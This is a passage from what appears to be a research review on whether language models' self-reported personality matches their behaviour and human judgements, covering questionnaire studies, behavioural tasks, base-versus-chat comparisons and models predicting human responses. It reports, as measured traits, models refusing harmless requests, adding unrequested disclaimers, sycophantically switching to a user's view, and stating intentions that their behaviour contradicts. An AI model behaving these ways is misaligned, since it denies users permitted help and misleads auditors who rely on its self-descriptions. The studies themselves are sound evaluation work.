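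Users also found the disagreeable chatbots disagreeable, rating their agreeableness 1.69 on average, close to the chatbots' self-report of 1.50. If post-training prevented GPT-4o from acting disagreeably, as Huang and Hadfi's explanation suggests, users should have rated these chatbots much higher. The results may differ because Zou and colleagues' prompts described one trait in the strongest terms available, while Huang and Hadfi's set five traits at once, many at moderate levels.

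The chatbot's task also affected how much of a trait users could see. The difference in rated conscientiousness between high- and low-conscientiousness chatbots was 1.40 points in travel planning but almost zero in emotional support and teaching. Carelessness is easy to notice in a travel plan, but a short supportive chat gives a chatbot few opportunities to forget something. A low observer rating can therefore mean that the chatbot had no chance to show the trait.

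Zou and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' self-reports correlate only weakly with users' impressions and with how good users thought the interaction was. Both this study and Huang and Hadfi's measure how well a chat model's self-report in an assigned role matches its performance of that role, so they provide little evidence about the personality people would see in the model's ordinary replies.

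### Ratings of models without an assigned character

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared the models' ordinary self-reports with their ordinary replies. Earlier failures may have occurred because the Big Five are the wrong traits for a language model, so the study used 300 questionnaire items about things chat models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers.

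Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. A factor analysis of 240 of the items found five traits:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution and refusal of ambiguous requests
- boldness: originality and confident opinions
- verbosity: preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help

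The 100 items that Contreras kept make an excellent questionnaire by the usual internal checks. The alphas are between 0.93 and 0.97, and the same factors appeared when Contreras analysed each half of the data separately.

Each of the 25 models then replied five times to each of 20 ordinary requests, giving 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on the five traits. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated all 2,500 except those from its own developer's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

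| Trait | Self-report with human raters | Self-report with model judges | Human raters with model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.13** | **0.51** |

Models' self-descriptions barely predicted how people rated them. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

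The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, which is too low to be explained by noise in the human ratings. Unreliable ratings would limit the correlation even if self-reports were perfect, but Contreras estimates that limit at between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. Guardedness is the clearest example, because its human ratings were the most reliable and still correlated at −0.14 with self-reports.

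However, 25 models give only a rough estimate for any one trait. The 95% interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and the one for responsiveness from −0.21 to 0.46. The study rules out a substantial match on average, but some traits could still match substantially. Verbosity may be a real exception, though models that described themselves as wordy showed little tendency to write longer replies (a correlation of 0.12).

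The responsiveness results are a reason for caution in using language models as observers. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so a researcher who relied on model judges would have concluded that self-report was fairly accurate. The difference between the two correlations is just significant (p = 0.04) in a single uncorrected test. If the difference is real, models' self-reports and model judges' ratings may both reflect an idea of good assistance that human readers don't share. Huang and Hadfi's observer models matched people's ratings better than self-reports did, but the characters in their experiment differed far more from one another than ordinary chat models do.

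The questionnaire format may also be part of the problem. Some of the 300 items were statements to agree with, and others were short scenarios with four possible actions. For the same tendency, the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, so the two kinds of self-report can't both match what people see.

### Missing ratings of base models

None of the observer studies described here had people rate both a base model and its chat version. They show that a chat model's self-report is a poor guide to the impression it makes, but not whether RLHF made the match better or worse. Training on people's preferences might improve the match by changing a model's replies and self-descriptions in the same direction, or worsen it by mostly teaching the model what to say about itself.

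Base models don't hold conversations in the usual format, but they can continue a script, so a direct test would be possible. A base model and its RLHF-trained version could each write one speaker's lines in the same set of scenes, and raters could score the speaker's personality without knowing which version wrote the lines. The raters would need to judge coherence separately, because a base model that wandered off the subject might otherwise get a low conscientiousness rating just for being hard to follow.

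### Four behavioural tasks

*RealBehavior* tested behaviour by asking models what they would do. Han and colleagues gave models something to do instead. They used 12 chat models, six of them the small ones from their comparison with base models and six of them larger, and adapted four tasks from psychology:

- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, so turning over more cards is riskier.
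- **Stereotyping.** The model matches names or terms from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". The score measures how lopsided the matches are.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions, some of them about made-up things, and states its confidence twice. One score compares its first confidence rating with its accuracy, and the other compares the two confidence ratings.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. The score records whether it switches to the user's side.

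Research on people predicts the direction of most links between traits and tasks. For example, more extraverted people tend to take more risks, and people with better self-regulation tend to stereotype less. Han and colleagues checked whether the models' self-reports on the Big Five and self-regulation were linked to their behaviour in the same directions.

About 24% of the links between self-reports and behaviour were statistically significant. If the two were unrelated, about 5% should have been, so they do seem to be related. But only 52% of the significant links had the direction found in people, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

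The results were a little better for some large models. Counting all links, significant or not, 64% ran in the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, compared with 43–50% for the small Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above 50%. One such result among 12 models isn't strong evidence, because even if the true rate were 50% for every model, the chance of at least one appearing to beat it would be about one in four.

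In another experiment, Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply. The analysis used a model's score to predict whether it had received the agreeable prompt, and on average a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that it had by about 50. For sycophancy, the paper's introduction reports no significant effect, but some of the effects in the detailed results are significant. The coefficients range from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three styles of prompt, and even the largest multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The prompt therefore changed the models' self-reports far more than it changed how often they gave in to a user.

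A prompt for high self-regulation had a similar result. Models reported more self-regulation, and their self-rated conscientiousness rose even more, but their risk-taking in the card task didn't change significantly.

The study analysed each model separately, which made a link between traits and behaviour hard to find. It tested whether a model turned over more cards in the runs where it reported more extraversion, and those runs differed only in temperature, system prompt and chance. Psychologists find trait effects by comparing different people, who vary much more than repeated runs of one model do. Contreras compared different models, which is closer to the method used with people, and still found little connection.

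All 12 models had been post-trained, so these experiments can't show whether post-training strengthened or weakened the link between self-reports and behaviour. Han and colleagues found that chat models describe themselves more consistently, but the experiments show that the models' behaviour doesn't match those descriptions.

### Broad traits and single acts

Some of the same researchers have since partly defended self-reports in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, since even a talkative person is sometimes quiet. The correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, whereas people's stated intention to do something correlates with doing it at about 0.47.

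Broad traits are more useful for predicting what someone does over many occasions, because the accidents of each occasion tend to cancel out. If a trait correlates at $r$ with each single act, and any two acts correlate at $c$, its correlation with the average of $k$ acts is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,c}}$$

If a questionnaire score correlates 0.20 with each single act, and the acts correlate 0.10 with one another, the score correlates 0.46 with the total of ten acts and 0.57 with the total of forty. Four tasks are therefore a severe test of a Big Five questionnaire, and a person's answers might not predict their behaviour on those tasks well either.

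This defence explains why so few links were significant, but not their directions. If the true correlation between a trait and a task were 0.20, as in people, an estimate from 27 runs would be significant only about 17% of the time, but a significant estimate would almost always be in the right direction. Only about half of Han and colleagues' significant links were in the right direction, so their models weren't simply showing a weak form of the human pattern.

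To test the defence, the researchers compared the Big Five with questions about a specific act. These questions follow the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts what people will do from their intentions, their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. For example, the researchers asked the model whether it is generally cautious (a Big Five item) and whether it intends to be careful when turning over cards in this game (the corresponding new item).

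Eleven models answered both kinds of question and did the four tasks. The questions and the task were in the same conversation in one version and in separate conversations in the other. The table shows the average correlations for the act-specific questions and the correlation between each model's behaviour in the two versions.

| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | In separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour |
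|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In a single conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the figure for people's intentions. The best Big Five correlations on the same tasks were 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 Big Five tests, three were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. If every true correlation had been 0.20, about 27 of the 88 should have been significant in the expected direction. In this experiment, the Big Five predicted the models' behaviour even less well than it predicts people's, though here too the researchers were comparing runs of one model rather than different individuals.

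Qwen did best in the earlier study, but that result also did not carry over. Its answers to act-specific questions correlated strongly with its behaviour (0.72), whereas its Big Five correlation was only 0.08.

Much of the success of the act-specific questions came from asking them in the same conversation as the behavioural task. The questions described a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just been asked about. When the researchers moved the questions to a separate conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. For risk-taking it fell from 0.22 to 0.12, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly stable between the two versions (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour wasn't. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3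 70B, had a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations.

Honesty held up best. A model's attitude to stating its confidence accurately still correlated at 0.53 with how it did so in another conversation.

The stereotyping result was just as stable, but when a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, it went on to make more stereotyped matches. The researchers count this as support for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a prejudice sometimes show the same pattern. Even so, an auditor who trusted the model's stated intention would be misled. Including this task lowers the overall average in a single conversation from 0.40 to 0.25.

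Giving the models 30 different characters to play didn't help either. Self-reports became more stable from one conversation to the next in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But models whose self-reports hadn't matched their behaviour in separate conversations still showed no match, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

The defence therefore works only in part. Specific questions can predict a model's behaviour much better than the Big Five, but for most models they do so reliably only when the model's answers are still in the conversation. Contreras had already addressed two of the usual objections by asking about tendencies that chat models actually have and by averaging behaviour over many replies, but the match between self-reports and human ratings was still close to zero.

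Researchers comparing a base model with its chat version should give the questionnaire and the behavioural task in separate conversations. A chat model is trained to take account of everything the user has said, so answering a questionnaire first may affect its later behaviour more than a base model's. That could make the chat model's self-report seem more accurate than it is.

### One base model and its chat version

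Of the studies here, only *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) compares the behaviour of a base model with that of its chat version. Its Model Temperament Index scores models on four dimensions of behaviour, none of them from the Big Five. Jeong tested ten small models, including the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dimension | What the score measures | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | How much answers change with the wording or setting | 0.56 | 0.16 |
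| Compliance | How often the model drops an opinion when the user objects | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Sociality | How many more caring words it uses when a request mentions distress | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Resilience | How well the quality of its answers holds up under difficult conditions | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The chat version gave steadier answers, coped better with difficult requests and gave way to the user in half of the scenarios, but it was hardly more sociable than the base version. That last result, if right, is surprising, because agreeableness usually rose after post-training in the questionnaire studies. Jeong suggests that pretraining may determine a model's sociality, but calls this a hypothesis that needs testing on other models.

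One pair of models can't support a general claim, and this pair may be unusual. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had the second-lowest sociality score of the nine post-trained models, and the highest score was 0.38. A more sociable chat model might have gained much more over its base version.

The automatic scoring is a bigger problem, because it makes a base model's temperament hard to distinguish from its difficulty with the format. To measure compliance, a program looked for phrases such as "I believe" and checked whether the stated opinion later reversed. A base model that never stated a clear opinion would score zero, the same as one that stated an opinion and kept it. The studies by Yao and colleagues and by Huang and Cai don't resolve this ambiguity, because their findings conflict on how readily base models give way to users.

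The resilience score has a similar weakness. It divides the quality of a model's answers under pressure by their quality in normal conditions, so a model that answers equally badly in both gets a perfect score. The base model scored 0.17 when requests became overloaded with detail, 0.45 when they contained contradictions, and 1.00 when they contained false claims, such as the claim that Seoul is no longer the capital of South Korea. Jeong thinks the base model resisted the false claims because it hadn't learned to cooperate with the user. Its answers may also have been too incoherent for the program to detect that the model had accepted the claims.

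The sociality score depends on counts of words such as "support", "team" and "morale". In the published example of an emotional request, the team is exhausted and morale is low, so a model could raise its score just by repeating the request. No human raters checked any of these scores.

Jeong attributes all the differences to RLHF, although they reflect the whole of post-training. The base model also needed a different prompt format, which could account for some of the gap. A stronger study would use several pairs of models, with checkpoints after each stage of training, and have people score at least a sample of the replies. If the same models also answered a Big Five questionnaire, researchers could see whether a stage of training that raises self-reported agreeableness also makes a model treat people more agreeably.

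## Testing how well models reproduce the answers of real people

In the fifth meaning of "human-like", a model is human-like if it can predict what real people answer, regardless of how it describes itself or what impression it makes. To test this, the researcher shows the model a question that somebody has already answered and checks the probability the model assigns to that person's answer.

### Negative log-likelihood

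The usual score for this test is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of human answers, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. Each answer has a loss of $-\ln p_i$, and lower is better. Suppose someone chose "Moderately Accurate" for "Am the life of the party". If a model gave that option a probability of 0.4, the loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. At a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, the same as guessing uniformly among five options. The loss is 0 at a probability of 1 and 4.61 at a probability of 0.01.

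Because the cost climbs so steeply near zero, a model that always gives the same answer does badly whenever people disagree. In this invented example, six people out of ten call a statement accurate and four call it inaccurate:

| Model | Probability of "accurate" | Cost for each of the six | Cost for each of the four | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the split | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
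| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Nearly certain | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.85 |

The nearly certain model gives the majority answer the highest probability but still scores far worse than guessing. Accuracy, the share of people whose answer was the model's top choice, is 60% for both this model and the one that matches the split in people's answers.

RLHF could cause this kind of damage because it can make a model's divided answers nearly unanimous. If people split 60–40 on a question and the model shifts from the same 60–40 split to 99–1, its most likely answer stays the same but its NLL nearly triples.

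*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that an NLL of zero would mean perfect prediction of every human choice. In the example, no model that knows only the question can average less than 0.67, because the people disagree. It therefore makes more sense to compare two models on the same answers than to compare either with zero.

### A result in favour of human feedback

*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared people with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: the original, an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF. The tasks tested subject–verb agreement, judgements of whether sentences are acceptable, and knowledge of events. The RLHF version's answers, including its mistakes, were significantly more human-like. Its uncertainty also closely tracked how much people differed from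 one another, which would not be expected if RLHF had made it overconfident.

*LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025), a later paper by the same team, gives more detail on the agreement task. The models had to continue fragments such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People often wrongly choose "are" here because the nearest noun is plural. The original model, davinci, was right on 97% of fragments of this type, and the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, on 28%. Across nine sentence types, the correlation between the model's success rates and people's was −0.04 for davinci and 0.86 for text-davinci-003.

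The researchers suggest that human raters may have unconsciously preferred some answers containing agreement errors, so that RLHF amplified mistakes already in the model's training text. They call the results preliminary, and each correlation is based on only nine data points. The 95% interval is about 0.46 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.86, and about −0.69 to 0.64 for the correlation of −0.04. A correlation also doesn't measure how often the errors occur. It would be just as high if people got the hardest sentences right 80% of the time and the model 28%.

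The two models also differ in more than RLHF. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), text-davinci-003 comes from a line of models trained on code and also had supervised fine-tuning. Either step might have changed how it handles verbs. Comparing it with text-davinci-002 would come much closer to isolating the effect of RLHF.

### Predicting 208,021 participants

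Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a far larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, published in May. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, with the instructions, the material and every response in order. In one experiment, people press one key if a string such as "seaplane" is an English word and another if it isn't. The model reads the transcript, and the NLL is calculated only from the probabilities it gives to the person's responses.

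The team compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families with their post-trained versions. They expressed each difference in negative log-likelihood as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and averaged it over the experiments. Post-trained models predicted people less well than base models, with an average $d$ of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

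These effects are small. If the costs followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean that a random response from the instruction-tuned model had a higher cost than a random response from the base model about 53% of the time. The finding is still convincing because the base model had the lower cost in almost every direct comparison. The chat format doesn't explain the difference, since the main results use plain text for all the models, and the instruction-tuned models did even worse with their own chat markers.

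The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same generations, so the gap may have widened because chat models kept less of that improvement, even if the latest ones predict people no worse than older chat models did.

Binz and colleagues also checked whether the post-trained models had merely become too certain, like the nearly certain model in the table above. They found that accuracy was also lower on the experiments with a fixed set of choices. Excess certainty alone can't explain this, because it would leave the models' top choices unchanged, but it could still account for much of the rise in NLL. Flattening each post-trained model's probabilities by the amount that gives it the lowest NLL would show how much of the rise remains.

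Like other comparisons of base and chat models, this one can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Binz and colleagues suggest that RLHF moves models away from predicting human language and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts and biases with correct answers. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them separately.

### Centaur, a model trained on what people did

Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The method was next-word prediction, as in SFT, but the model learned only from the words that recorded a human response. The added parameters amounted to 0.15% of the original number. The table gives the NLL on people or tasks that weren't in the training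 data, next to models that psychologists had designed for each particular task:

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Centaur | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.92 | 1.65 | none |

In the first row, the fall from 0.58 to 0.44 means the typical probability (the geometric mean) assigned to a person's actual choice rose from 56% to 64%. In the 2026 study, Centaur also predicted people better than the model it came from on tasks outside its training data, with an average $d$ of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This improvement is about twice the size of the usual loss from post-training.

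The effect of training therefore depends on what it rewards. Centaur learned from what people did, whereas RLHF trains a model to write what people like to read, and the two can be very different. For example, someone may lose their temper in a bargaining game and still give the highest rating to an answer that recommends patience.

A model may predict people's answers well without reaching them the way people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* examines a task in which each first choice leads to a second one, and finds no explicit mechanism in Centaur for judging a first choice by where it leads. People judge first choices at least partly this way, yet Centaur still predicts their choices fairly well.

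### Why the studies disagree

The results may depend partly on the task. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of base and chat models on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games involving bargaining, persuasion, negotiation, and repeated choices about whether to cooperate. In each comparison, the model whose probabilities correlated better with the human decisions won. After the researchers excluded pairs with unusable or very poor predictions, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. They also won about five times as often as chat models whether both received plain text or both received the chat format. Asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the chat models, which won only 3 of 108 comparisons under that prompt.

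Chat models predicted people's choices better than base models did when there was no history between the players. They won about four times as many comparisons as base models in single-round games and about twice as many in choices between two lotteries. They were also ahead in the opening round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict what people ought to do. That works when people stay close to the textbook solution, but fails once they start to bluff or retaliate.

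| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues | davinci and text-davinci-003 | Verb agreement | Correlation over nine sentence types | RLHF model |
| Binz and colleagues (2026) | Matched pairs, three families | Hundreds of experiments | NLL of each response | Base models |
| Shapira and colleagues | Matched pairs, 23 families | Games with several rounds | Correlation with each decision | Base models |
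| Shapira and colleagues | Matched pairs | Single-round games and lotteries | Correlation with the share of people choosing an option | Chat models |

The subject matter of the GPT-3 study can't explain why its result differs from that of Binz and colleagues. Psych-201 includes language experiments, among them judgements of grammar, and language was one of the two areas where post-training did the most harm. (The other was reasoning.)

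The choice of measure is a more plausible explanation. Suppose 60%, 50% and 40% of people choose the first option in three lotteries, and a model gives that option probabilities of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the average NLL is 1.46, about twice what the model would get by giving every option a probability of 0.50. A correlation can be high when a model puts the questions in the right order, even if it is overconfident in this way. This might also explain why chat models did better on lotteries in one 2026 study, while post-training made predictions worse in every area of the other, including risky choices.

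The results also depend on which models are compared. The GPT-3 result comes from two models with different ancestry, and the gap in Qwen2 was close to zero, so early post-training may have done little harm or even some good. For recent models, the matched pairs are much better evidence that post-training as a whole makes most human behaviour harder to predict. It is still unclear whether RLHF in the strict sense helps or hurts, because neither side of the disagreement has tested it alone.

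### How much of this concerns personality?

The published list of experiments that Psych-201 adds to Psych-101 includes none where the task is to fill in a personality questionnaire. The added experiments cover topics such as gambling, learning from rewards, word meanings and moral dilemmas, and Psych-101 covers similar topics. Psych-201 does include questionnaire answers, but as background information about the participants. We therefore can't assume that an effect of 0.11 averaged over such tasks also applies to the Big Five.

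It isn't clear which way the effect should go. The games favoured chat models when there was no history of moves and countermoves, and a questionnaire item has none. It also has no correct answer, though it often has a flattering one. A chat model might predict people well on "Sympathize with others' feelings", where most people give the flattering answer, and badly on "Have frequent mood swings", where many admit to a fault.

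In the essay *Should we train LLMs to be human?*, members of the team behind the Pinocchio dimension hypothesize that developers may be training out human traits such as neuroticism because nobody wants a chatbot to burst into tears. They also ask whether a model that no longer behaves like a person loses the ability to predict one.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. The public dataset that Sühr and colleagues used contains about a million people's answers to a 50-item questionnaire. A researcher could show a base model and its chat version 49 of a person's answers, measure the probability each model gives to the remaining answer, and repeat this for several thousand people. Running the same test on checkpoints from before and after RLHF would show what RLHF contributes.

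### Emotion ratings at six stages of training

*Too Categorical to be Human*, a study of emotions, comes closest to a stage-by-stage comparison with people. In it, 72 Americans imagined everyday situations, each with a named emotion such as guilt or pride, and rated them on 17 scales, including how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took. Language models rated the same 270 situations. The researchers then measured how far apart the ratings for different emotions were and how much the ratings varied within each emotion.

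People's ratings for different emotions overlap a good deal. A simple classifier that predicted the emotion from a set of ratings scored only 0.26 out of 1 on human ratings (by macro-F1, which weights all 15 emotions equally), compared with 0.63 to 0.80 on ratings from eight recent models. The models give much the same ratings to different cases of guilt, and these ratings are quite unlike the ones they give to shame.

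To see where in training this arises, the researchers tested six checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. At the earliest checkpoint, both the variation within an emotion and the distance between emotions were smaller than in people. The distance changed most during mid-training, a late phase of text prediction that used a lot of reasoning material. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made no meaningful difference to either measure. Comparing the finished base model with its chat version would have missed the main change, which happened before the base model was finished.

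Post-training made the model more certain of its ratings. The researchers excluded this change from their main measure by recording only the most probable point on each scale. A negative log-likelihood (NLL) test on the same checkpoints would have included it, so post-training could leave the structure of the ratings intact and still make individual people's ratings less probable. These results don't cover RLHF in the strict sense, because OLMo 3 wasn't trained with it.

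### Simulated samples of respondents

Some researchers have a model generate a sample of completed questionnaires, instead of using its probabilities, and compare that sample with a human one. This tests whether the model is "human-like" in the second and third senses, with a realistic spread and realistic relations among traits.

*Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) compared 111 Italian students with two samples of 150 from GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered repeatedly as an Italian university student for one sample, and as students with randomly chosen ages, genders, subjects, housing situations and job statuses for the other. The questionnaire had ten items, two per trait.

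Both simulated samples were more agreeable, extraverted and open than the real students, and less conscientious. Answers from the general prompt varied very little, as other studies have found for chat models. The individual descriptions increased the variation, though not to the human level, and did not improve the correlations between traits. Several correlations had the wrong sign, especially those involving neuroticism. Carpi and De Vincenzo measured how closely each sample's ten correlations between traits matched the human ones. The similarity was 0.37 for the general prompt and 0.08 for the individual descriptions.

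With only ten correlations to compare, the difference between 0.37 and 0.08 could easily be due to chance, so the ranking of the two prompts is less believable than the mismatch with people. Carpi and De Vincenzo suspect that each detail in a description triggers a stereotype for one trait at a time, with nothing to connect the traits as a person's history does.

Simulated people don't always vary too little, however. Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, had GPT-4o write descriptions of 826 students at Spanish universities, matched to a real sample by age and gender, and then answer a 24-item Eysenck questionnaire as each of them. Scores run from 0 to 6, with standard deviations in brackets:

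| Scale | Real students | Simulated students |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.56 (1.83) | 2.21 (2.67) |
| Neuroticism | 2.52 (1.85) | 3.28 (2.33) |
| Psychoticism (impulsiveness, trouble with rules) | 1.71 (1.20) | 1.04 (1.05) |
| Lie scale (lower means more flattering answers) | 3.29 (1.61) | 0.61 (0.60) |

On extraversion, the simulated students varied more than real ones, with a standard deviation of 2.67. The largest possible with their average of 2.21 is 2.89, which would require every student to score either 0 or 6, so most of them were close to one extreme or the other. Cronbach's alpha was 0.97, which for six items of similar variance implies an average correlation of about 0.84 between items. GPT-4o seems to have treated each student as either an extravert or not and answered all six items accordingly. On the lie scale, by contrast, nearly all the simulated students gave flattering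 answers.

Neither study included a base model, so they can't show whether RLHF caused these distortions. A single measure of spread can also be misleading, because the students GPT-4o simulated varied too much on one scale and too little on another.

### Why a persona can fit a group and miss the individual

Ferreira and colleagues' simulated women scored higher on neuroticism than the simulated men in all six languages tested, and the real women scored higher than the real men. The simulation therefore reproduced the direction of the group difference, but this is very little evidence of how well it reproduced any one student's answers.

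For example, women scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness in one of the large samples used earlier for norms. A model that predicted the female average for every woman and the male average for every man would get both group averages exactly right, along with the overall average for any mix of men and women. But its typical (root-mean-square) error for an individual would be only about 4% lower than if it predicted the overall average for everyone, because people of the same gender differ from one another nearly as much as people in general do.

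Making the simulated sample look more realistic can make the individual predictions worse. If a model varies its simulated women's scores around the female average as much as real women's scores vary, the group has the right average and spread. But each simulated score is a random draw unrelated to the real woman it represents, and the typical error is about 41% higher than if the model gave every woman the female average.

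Binz and colleagues tested whether background information helps models predict the responses of real participants. They placed a short interview before each transcript, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The interview's effect on prediction ranged from $d$ = −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and instruction-tuned models. The effect was just as small in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter.

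The test made it hard for personas to help, because the transcript also showed the model everything the person had done so far. When a transcript already includes fifty of someone's choices, adding their age may help little. A persona could be more useful for predicting the first answer, or for a questionnaire given with no history, as in most simulated samples.

Personality descriptions can also make a model's ratings less like people's. In the emotion study, the researchers told eight models to be high or low in one of the Big Five traits. The models' emotion categories became less rigid, and in that respect more like people's, but in 81% of the combinations of model and personality, the ratings moved further from those of the human sample. Telling models to be low in agreeableness moved their ratings furthest.
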